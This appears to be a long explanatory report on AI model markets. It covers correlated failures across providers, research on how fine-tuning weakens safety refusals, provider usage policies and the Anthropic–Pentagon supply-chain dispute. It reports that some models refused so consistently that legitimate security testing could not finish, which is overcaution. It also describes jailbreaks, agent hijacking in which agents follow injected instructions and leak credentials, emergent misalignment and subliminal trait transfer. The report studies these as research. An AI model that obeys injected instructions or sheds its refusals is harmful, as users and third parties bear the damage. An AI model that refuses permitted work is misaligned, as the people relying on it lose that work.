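If the provider's name is a poor guide, a buyer needs another way to find models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for one using 38 models from 20 providers. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program compressed two models' answers together. Text compresses better when it repeats patterns, so two models that build sentences similarly score as similar. They adjusted the score for the length of the answers and the characters they contained.

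They then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions. On all ten, pairs that were further apart on the compression measure shared fewer wrong answers. After they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.22, which corresponds to only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Differences in what the answers meant didn't predict fewer shared errors after they controlled for the compression measure, so two models that express different opinions may still make the same mistakes.

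Tieman and Markou measure the two kinds of overlap separately, as two probabilities that they multiply together. The first is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, and the second is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. More diverse pairs did better on both. For a company with a backup model, the first probability determines how often the backup fails to help, and the second determines how often nobody notices the failure.

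Choosing models for diversity helped only modestly in practice. Tieman and Markou formed groups of five models that answered by majority vote. Groups chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. The diverse groups also gave slightly more right answers. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups mostly just left more questions unanswered. Tieman and Markou think the effect is small partly because the 20 providers' models differ so little.

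### More providers, but how much more independence?

Market shares can make a market look more diverse than it is. Enterprise spending on model APIs is about as concentrated as a market with 2.5 equal providers. If the errors of any two providers' models have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for averaging forecasts, 2.5 equal providers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten equal providers would be equivalent to about 1.8, and no number of providers would be equivalent to more than 2. Halving the correlation to 0.25 would have about the same effect as quadrupling the number of providers, because the original 2.5 providers would then also be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

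The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, because nobody has measured the correlation between the products that companies sell. Leaderboards test models on their own, whereas a travel agency's chatbot also has instructions, a booking database and perhaps a person who checks large refunds. Two agencies that use the same model but different databases may quote different wrong fares, so the correlation between models could overstate the correlation between products. It could also understate it, for instance if chatbots built on different models all look up refund rules on the same outdated website.

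Leaderboards also count every model once, however many people use it. An average over 349 mostly open-weight models is a poor guide to the handful that receive most of the spending. A multiple-choice test gives every wrong answer the same weight, even though a chatbot that misstates a museum's opening hours does far less damage than one that gives out another customer's itinerary. Even Toups and colleagues, who studied commercial services, tested them on standard datasets rather than on the cases customers sent.

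None of this applies to outages. If two providers rely on different cloud companies, one can keep a chatbot running when the other goes offline, even if both models would give the same wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to track correlations between models, which would require no new tests because the models have already answered the same questions. Studying products would take more work, because researchers would have to put the same refund dispute or set of symptoms to many companies' finished systems and record which cases all of them got wrong. Hiring is a natural starting point, since New York City already requires audits of hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on what happens when several employers use the same algorithm.

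## Experiments on what a fine-tuned model keeps of its base model's safety

A company that adapts a foundation model starts with whatever safety the base model has, but fine-tuning changes some of it, often without the company noticing. A provider's safety work helps downstream products only if it survives adaptation. To measure how much survives, researchers usually give a model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and count how often it complies.

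### The choice of base model

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Another test covered agent hijacking, in which an agent follows malicious instructions it finds in material it is working on, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to do this than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

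CAISI isn't neutral. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary on American dominance. But its later findings have been less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on this Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones.

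The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly reacts to openly stated bad intentions. But Claude's refusals may make it useless to a company that wants to test its own software for security flaws.

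CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their providers' external filters on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers. That is the right comparison for a travel agency choosing between using Claude through an API and running its own copy of GLM-5.2. It doesn't show which company trained the safer model, because the filters may account for much of the difference. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own API might give different results.

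Downstream safety depends on a base model's abilities as well as its refusals. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Equally weak safeguards are more dangerous in Kimi K3 than in GLM-5.2 because Kimi K3 can get further in an attack.

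Safety results aren't available for every model builders might choose. CAISI (2026) published results on DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost but none on refusals or hijacking. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it tested capability and censorship. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was prompted in Chinese and 7% in English. A company that tests its chatbot only in English could miss such a difference.

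### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A provider can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model, so that less depends on refusals. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing it in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

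Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, notes that Moonshot removed the material from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning. The company didn't pretrain a new model, so K3.1 Pro presumably keeps what K3 had already learned about hacking. Better general programming skills probably also make the model better at finding and exploiting flaws.

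Moonshot's decision affects everyone who uses these weights, which could be a large group because Kimi leads US enterprise spending on open-weight models. A security team that wants the model for defence loses the same 9.5 points as an attacker and can't negotiate an exception, though either could try to train the skill back in with its own data. An attacker could also switch to another open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the same tasks according to Moonshot.

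### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless questions and answers made models comply with harmful requests more often. They tested the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model. Other researchers later got similar results by fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, θ, to reduce

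loss = −Σ log p_θ(answer | question)

where the sum runs over all the examples. In other words, it makes the sample answers more probable. If the travel agency's ten thousand old emails contain only helpful replies, every example rewards answering and none rewards refusing. The formula also ignores any request that isn't in the data. The model's response to a question about making a weapon can therefore change as a side effect, and nothing in the training corrects it.

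Refusals may be especially easy to disturb. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe research suggesting that refusal depends on a small part of the space of possible weight changes, and that broad training can overwrite this part. They add that other researchers dispute whether safety and ability can be separated this neatly.

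Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable the effect is in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each with 14,624 general questions and answers, none related to safety. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. These copies and 50 more from a second experiment made 150 fine-tuned models, which they tested on 440 unsafe requests.

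Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the case with the widest spread, Llama models trained on Dolly in the same way complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. A developer who fine-tunes and tests only once could get a low compliance rate by chance and wrongly conclude that the method is safe.

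In the second experiment, Fraser and colleagues tested whether the new data or the process of fine-tuning causes the damage. They kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with answers from the Llama model itself. Training the model on its own answers raised compliance far less, and one pass through the Dolly questions made it slightly safer. New content or an unfamiliar style of answer therefore seems to cause most of the damage.

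There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If the answers are a faithful random sample of what the model would say, then

average of ∇ log p_θ(answer | question) = 0

where ∇ is the direction in which training would move the weights. The pushes from different answers cancel out on average, so the model has little reason to change. Answers written by somebody else push it consistently in some direction, and that direction may happen to weaken refusals.

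### Which harmless data do the most damage

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspected that guardrails are weakest when the provider's safety data resemble the customer's fine-tuning data. Commercial providers seldom publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own version. They taught a pretrained Llama 2 model to follow instructions, with or without safety examples, and then fine-tuned it on four datasets: Alpaca, SAMSum (message conversations with summaries), 100 harmless list-style questions taken from Alpaca, and 100 deliberately harmful examples.

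The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses. The last column compares the gap between the two models after fine-tuning with the 60-point gap before it, as a rough measure of how much of the safety training survived.

| Fine-tuning data | Model without safety examples | Model with all 7,774 safety examples | Share of the original gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 3.3% | 100% |
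| Alpaca | 55.3% | 32.3% | 38% |
| SAMSum | 55.7% | 29.7% | 43% |
| 100 harmless list-style questions | 79.0% | 69.7% | 16% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 64.0% | 19% |

About two fifths of the original difference survived ordinary fine-tuning. The hundred harmless list-style questions weakened safety slightly more than the hundred harmful examples did, so a provider that screens customers' data only for harmful content would miss a serious risk.

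The evidence on similarity is weaker. After training on Alpaca, models with 5,000 safety examples gave harmful responses to 44.7% of requests if those examples resembled Alpaca, and 39.7% if they didn't. The gap grew to 10.33 points when Hsiung and colleagues also mixed some safety examples into the fine-tuning data. But with only 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse than either a similar or a dissimilar one. The number of safety examples mattered more consistently. After training on Alpaca, the model with all 7,774 was safer than any model with 5,000, and those were all safer than the models with 1,000.

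Hsiung and colleagues recommend that providers keep their safety data confidential, because attackers could search it for weak points. Downstream developers could then not check how closely their own data matches the provider's. A provider that runs the fine-tuning on its own computers has both datasets and could run this check for every customer.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) found an even larger effect in models that take spoken questions. The paper compared training on randomly chosen harmless recordings with training on harmless recordings that were close to harmful requests in meaning or sound. Before this training, Kimi-Audio, one of the three models, complied with 4.6% of harmful requests on the AdvBench test. It complied with 5.4% after training on a random quarter of one harmless dataset, and with 87.1% after training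 instead on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests.

The 87% comes from data that the researchers chose for its closeness to harmful content, so it's a poor estimate of what an ordinary customer would see. The figure also depends heavily on the test. On SafetyBench, a different set of requests, the same training raised compliance only from 14.2% to 26.3%. Training on randomly selected data still made the models less safe in most cases, though one random half of the data made Kimi-Audio slightly safer on AdvBench. The riskiest kind of similarity to harmful content was in the meaning of the words for Kimi-Audio and in the sound for Qwen2.5-Omni.

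Each of these models has an audio encoder, which turns sound into numbers for the language model to process, and fine-tuning left the encoder unchanged. Roh and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models still detected harmful content internally but no longer refused. They argue that in text models, fine-tuning can damage both detection and refusal because the two share the same weights.

### Derivatives from Hugging Face

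In laboratory experiments, researchers choose the training data, whereas a developer who downloads a derivative model usually gets one that a stranger trained for an unrelated purpose. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested such models from Hugging Face. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models, used a language model to score each derivative's documentation, and hand-picked a varied set from the best documented. For the main study, they kept derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B and compared each with the instruction-trained version of its base on 15 public tests.

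The table shows the change in points for the seven Llama derivatives. A positive number is an improvement.

| Derivative | Safety | Safety on cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
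| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Mean of the seven | −3.1 | −0.6 | +2.4 | −9.0 |

Han and Takahashi give larger average losses, 4.9 points for safety and 4.8 for cyber misuse. But their averages include the original Llama-3.2-1B, before instruction training, which is an ancestor of the safety-trained model rather than a derivative. Without that model, the average loss on cyber misuse nearly disappears, and Aegis-SFT-DPO accounts for about two thirds of the remaining safety loss.

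Six of the seven derivatives became less safe, mostly by a few points, a much smaller decline than in the laboratory experiments. All seven lost knowledge and reasoning ability. The Qwen derivatives were no less safe on average, but they refused more harmless requests than their base model. A travel agency that chose one might find its chatbot refusing customers' unusual but legitimate questions.

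"Abliterated" usually describes a model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals, yet the safety score of the model with that name fell by only 1.9 points. Either the removal did little or the score reflects much besides refusals. Because the models were few and chosen partly for their good documentation, the averages are weak evidence about the thousands of other derivatives. But the spread within one family shows that knowing a model's base isn't enough to predict how safe it is.

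### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also introduce faults that the base model didn't have. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly when asked questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. Roh and colleagues cite rates of up to 50% for this behaviour. They also mention later work that traced it to features inside the model resembling a badly behaved character, and found that further training on harmless data could suppress those features.

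A company wouldn't normally train its chatbot on insecure code, but the travel agency's old emails might include many in which staff misled customers about refunds. The agency would expect the chatbot to learn some bad habits about refunds and might test for those, but it wouldn't think to test the chatbot's medical advice. The experiment shows that a narrow test after fine-tuning can miss a broad change, though it doesn't show that misleading emails would cause one.

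Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that look meaningless, an effect that Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers acquired the same trait. Harmful tendencies also transferred this way, even after the researchers filtered the data.

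The effect generally depended on the teacher and the student having the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that if both start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. Training on numbers from an unrelated model doesn't have this effect, because the student's weights are arranged differently from that model's.

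Developers often train one model on another's answers because it's cheaper than paying people to write them. If most fine-tuned models come from one base model, more of this training happens between models that share a base, and a fault could spread through data that passed every inspection. The researchers deliberately gave the teacher models the traits, so the experiments don't measure how often faults spread this way between public models.

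### Do faults survive better than safeguards?

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that a base model's weaknesses can carry over to models fine-tuned from it. Together with the fine-tuning experiments, this suggests a pattern in which fine-tuned models keep their base model's weaknesses but lose its safeguards.

Part of that pattern comes from how researchers measure inheritance. Suppose fine-tuning preserves half of a model's faults and half of its safeguards. A study of faults would probably compare the fine-tuned model with unrelated models, which share some of those faults but probably fewer than half, and conclude that faults are inherited. A study of safeguards would compare the fine-tuned model with its base and conclude that half the protection was lost. Both conclusions would be correct, but they wouldn't show that faults survive fine-tuning better than safeguards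 do.

The experiment by Hsiung and colleagues allows a fairer comparison, because they gave models with and without safety examples the same fine-tuning and the same test. The model without safety examples gave harmful responses to 63.3% of requests before training on Alpaca and 55.3% afterwards, which is 87% of the original rate. The model with all the safety examples avoided harmful responses 96.7% of the time before and 67.7% afterwards, which is 70% of the original rate. After training on the hundred list-style questions, the first model's rate of harmful responses was 125% of its original level, and the second model's rate of avoiding them was 31% of its original level.

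The fault survived better in this experiment, but perhaps only because fine-tuning on helpful answers pushes models towards compliance. The same push should remove a fault such as refusing too often, and it may explain why code-instruct accepted 12.6 points more harmless requests than its base model, though the Qwen derivatives accepted fewer. Whether a trait survives probably depends more on the new training data than on whether the trait is good or bad.

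On this view, a gap in a model's skills should survive fine-tuning better than a refusal does. Refund emails contain nothing about exploiting software, so training on them wouldn't restore what Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The training might still make the model more willing to use the hacking skills it has. This is an inference from experiments on other models, and a test on Kimi's weights could easily prove it wrong.

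Even if faults and safeguards survived fine-tuning equally well, the result would be bad for safety. An attacker can succeed with one weakness that still works, so the developer needs the model to refuse in every case that matters.

### Small models and refusal tests

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, which researchers can afford to fine-tune many times. By comparison, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion, according to its Hugging Face page. Qi and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it isn't confined to tiny models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is now old. Fraser and colleagues included the closed model GPT-4o-mini in their fine-tuning experiments, but couldn't compare it directly with the others because OpenAI reveals too little about the fine-tuning process and gives customers too little control over it.

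The tests mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is only part of downstream safety. They don't show whether fine-tuning makes a chatbot more likely to invent a refund rule. It could well make this less likely, since the agency's emails contain the real rules. Losing refusals might matter little to an agency whose customers ask only about flights, but a lot to a company that counsels teenagers.

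A refusal test can also count a harmless answer as a failure. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama model complied with a request for hate speech but wrote something essentially inoffensive, while a Mistral model's answer to the same request was highly toxic. The test scored both answers the same. When the researchers measured toxicity separately, they found that fine-tuning had clearly raised the average toxicity of the Mistral model's answers but had changed the Llama model's average much less.

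Finished products have other protections, such as system prompts, filters and human review. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the provider's filters may still apply to the weakened model, while a company running its own copy has only the filters it installs. Few studies test fine-tuned models inside such products, so the measured loss of refusals could be much larger than the loss of safety customers experience.

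### Repairs and their costs

Researchers have proposed more than thirty repair methods. Seth and colleagues sort them into four groups and provide software, SafeTune, for comparing them under the same conditions.

| Repair | How it works | What the developer needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight patching | Adds back a change in weights associated with safety | The fine-tuned model and reference models for comparison | Seconds of computing |
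| Constrained fine-tuning | Limits damage to safety during training | The base model and the fine-tuning data | Hours of training |
| Unlearning | Trains the model against harmful content | Examples of what to forget and what to keep | Further training |
| Steering | Alters the model's internal activity as it answers | Control over how the model runs | A change to every answer, with no repaired model to pass on |

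The travel agency may not be able to use the cheapest fix. If it fine-tuned a model through an API, it has no weights to patch and has to rely on the provider. If it downloaded somebody else's derivative, it has the weights but probably lacks the training data it would need to repeat the fine-tuning with better protection. Unlearning requires somebody to write down the harmful content in advance, and Seth and colleagues note research in which a little further training brought back content a model had supposedly unlearned.

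Hsiung and colleagues tested two methods that add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Without either method, the model with the full set of safety examples gave harmful responses to 32.3% of requests after training on Alpaca. Mixing in safety examples as 3% of the data reduced this to 21.7%. The other method also trains the model to associate a secret phrase with safe behaviour, and the operator then adds the phrase to every conversation. This reduced harmful responses to 3.7%, almost the original level, but the model's usefulness score fell from 5.96 to 5.26.

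Easier measures worked on the audio models. Roh and colleagues brought harmful compliance close to zero either by choosing the training recordings furthest from harmful content or by adding a written safety instruction when the model was in use. An instruction takes little effort to add and needs no access to the weights. It may work so well on these models because they can still detect harmful requests. If so, it could be less effective on a text model that has lost some of that ability.

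Han and Takahashi designed a safety patch that developers can attach to any derivative of a base model and remove again without retraining. They make it once, by finding which change in the safety-trained base model's internal activity goes with safe answers and turning that change into a small weight update. On the Llama models, the patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than those models had lost. Across all four kinds of test, it recovered about 55% of the average loss. It recovered only 36% on the Qwen models, where gains in safety came with more refusals of harmless requests and a larger drop in general ability.

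A patch like this becomes more useful as more derivatives share a base. One patch for a popular Qwen model could work on thousands of derivatives, whereas a market with fifty base models would need fifty patches. But Alibaba can't install the patch on copies it doesn't control, and developers have to know which base a model came from to choose the right patch. Han and Takahashi also warn that publishing such patches is risky because related techniques can weaken refusals as well as strengthen them.

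A developer must then check that the repair worked. SafeTune reports an average refusal rate over seven tests, but Seth and colleagues caution that a higher rate doesn't certify a model as safe, because a model that refuses indiscriminately would also score well. They therefore measure refusals of harmless requests separately. Chance also complicates the check, because the 8.5-point gain on the Llama models is about as large as the 9-point difference that Fraser and colleagues found between fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. The tests aren't the same, and an average over several models varies less than a single run, but an agency that repairs one chatbot and tests it once could easily misjudge whether the repair helped.

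## Cases of providers' rules governing their customers

Fine-tuning can weaken the behaviour that a provider trained into its model, but the provider can also influence its customers by putting rules in the contract or refusing to sell. Suppose the travel agency wants its chatbot to write leaflets for a politician who promises to abolish the airport tax. The contract may forbid political campaigning, although the model would write the leaflets. Even if the contract allows campaigning, the provider may have trained the model to treat political questions evenly, which would make the leaflets lukewarm. Or the provider may close the agency's account.

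A contract term works only if somebody notices breaches or the customer fears the consequences. Behaviour trained into the model needs no enforcement and affects even customers who have never read the provider's rules. Refusing to supply a customer is the bluntest method, but it has little effect if the customer has a good substitute.

### Acceptable use policies

A provider makes its acceptable use policy binding by including it in the terms of service or, for many open-weight models, in the licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned disinformation, and 26 banned harassment. Far fewer mentioned political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7) or surveillance (7). Anthropic's policy had 69 restrictions, OpenAI's 46 and the company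 Writer's 14.

These counts partly reflect how the companies word their policies. Klyman counted a restriction only where the wording was nearly identical, so a policy that banned all illegal uses without naming weapons would not count as restricting weapons. A short policy with broad bans can be stricter than a long one with narrow bans.

A provider can punish a breach by limiting a customer's queries or closing the account, but Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how often customers broke a rule or lost access. Enforcement is even harder for open-weight models. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the Llama 2 licence, so Meta's use restrictions formally applied to them, but Meta couldn't see how they were used.

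### Thirty policies or two?

Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of enterprise API spending, so a company that wants a leading model will often choose between two policies rather than thirty. Variety among the other 28 matters little to such a company compared with whether the two leaders' policies differ.

The usage policies that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in autumn 2025 were similar on medical advice. OpenAI banned tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic required a qualified professional to review health advice in consumer products, and required the customer to disclose its use of AI. They differed on politics. OpenAI banned political campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic had just narrowed a similar ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt elections or target voters. A customer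 could therefore have used Claude, but not GPT, to write an honest campaign leaflet.

Customers have a real choice when the leading providers' rules differ, apart from the cost of switching, but when the leaders agree, they can set a rule for a whole industry. A start-up that can't afford a doctor to review its symptom checker, as the shared rule requires, would have to build on a smaller provider's model or an open-weight one. The rule may well protect patients, and the companies can introduce it much faster than a legislature could. But the start-up has no say in it, and nobody outside the two companies decides whether it is too strict or too lax.

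A large customer may also sign different terms from the published policy. Klyman notes that providers often sign custom contracts with cloud companies and other distributors, and that outsiders can't tell how much these contracts change the rules. Providers also use their policies to keep out competitors and certain industries.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic gave the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and assist in offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which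 an AI system would kill without human control.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

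On January 9, 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Hegseth said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that this second threat implied the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

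Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the clauses that started the dispute. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model already in use there. The version of Claude made for national security customers had a monitoring system, but it could only record risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see.

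### Which court ruled on what

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Its San Francisco case also covered the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media.

| Measure | What it barred | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's products by federal agencies | District court in San Francisco | Blocked on August 27, 2026 |
| Hegseth's order | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | District court in San Francisco | Blocked on August 27, 2026 |
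| Designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code | Anthropic as a supplier for national security systems | District court in San Francisco | Struck down on August 27, 2026 |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it | D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

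Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that section 3252 targets covert acts such as sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. She also held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

The 2018 law is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges held that it covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that motives were irrelevant under this law. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

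The courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason. The D.C. Circuit's majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and so rejected the free speech claim.

Further rulings are likely in both cases. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The designation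 under the 2018 law remains in effect until a court decides otherwise.

### The case for each side

The government's best argument holds even if Anthropic acts in good faith. The Pentagon will eventually need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic decides how to train them. A company that considers some lawful missions unacceptable might train a model to limit its help with them, perhaps without intending to limit its help with anything else. The Pentagon might discover this only in the middle of an operation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority called this prospect "deeply sobering". The judges also accepted that Hegseth could blacklist Anthropic instead of reviewing each contractor's uses of Claude.

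There is also the democratic argument that voters can remove the officials who direct the military but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The two restrictions had applied for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version of Claude before using it, and government lawyers conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

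The wide reading of the 2018 law is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because every provider shapes its models through training. If that is enough to create a risk of manipulation, the Pentagon could threaten any provider that refuses a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's petition makes a similar argument.

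The government's case is strongest as a reason not to buy Claude, and Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to make that choice. It is weaker as a reason to call the company a security risk. That label depends on whether a supplier that openly refuses some uses is more likely to alter its product secretly, and Lin found nothing in the record to suggest it is. One could even argue that such a supplier is less likely to do so, since a company planning sabotage would want to sign the contract.

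The dispute suggests that large providers can't always set the rules. Anthropic has the largest share of enterprise API spending, but it couldn't get the Pentagon to accept two clauses. Hegseth could point to rival suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within days. If Anthropic had been the only capable provider, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms or force it to sell.

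Concentration can also help a government impose its own rules. When a few companies supply nearly all the leading models, a government that wants to remove a restriction needs to pressure only those few. Hegseth's January memorandum covered every AI contract at the Pentagon. Providers may find it simpler to loosen a policy for everyone than to maintain a separate one for the military, although Anthropic did maintain separate policies.

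### What the dispute meant for contractors

Hegseth's February order, read literally, would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write advertisements. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority for it. But before Lin suspended the order on March 26, more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic what it meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the Pentagon.

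The designation under the 2018 law is narrower and restricts contractors' use of Claude only for work on Pentagon contracts. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's briefing from July, explains that the standard contract clauses require a contractor to look for covered uses, report any it finds within three business days and plan how to deal with them.

Contractors received conflicting demands. Some Pentagon offices sent a form with two boxes, and at least one form was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either. Some large contractors wrote their own versions for their subcontractors, asking whether any supplier further down the chain used Claude, whether the company planned to use it and how fast the company could remove it. Many cited the federal law on false statements, so a careless answer could have legal consequences. A subcontractor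 with several customers might receive several different forms in one week.

These questions are hard to answer because many products, like many applications on Hugging Face, don't disclose their base model. A contractor may have to ask its software suppliers, which may have to ask theirs. Trade associations told the court that some members would need to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

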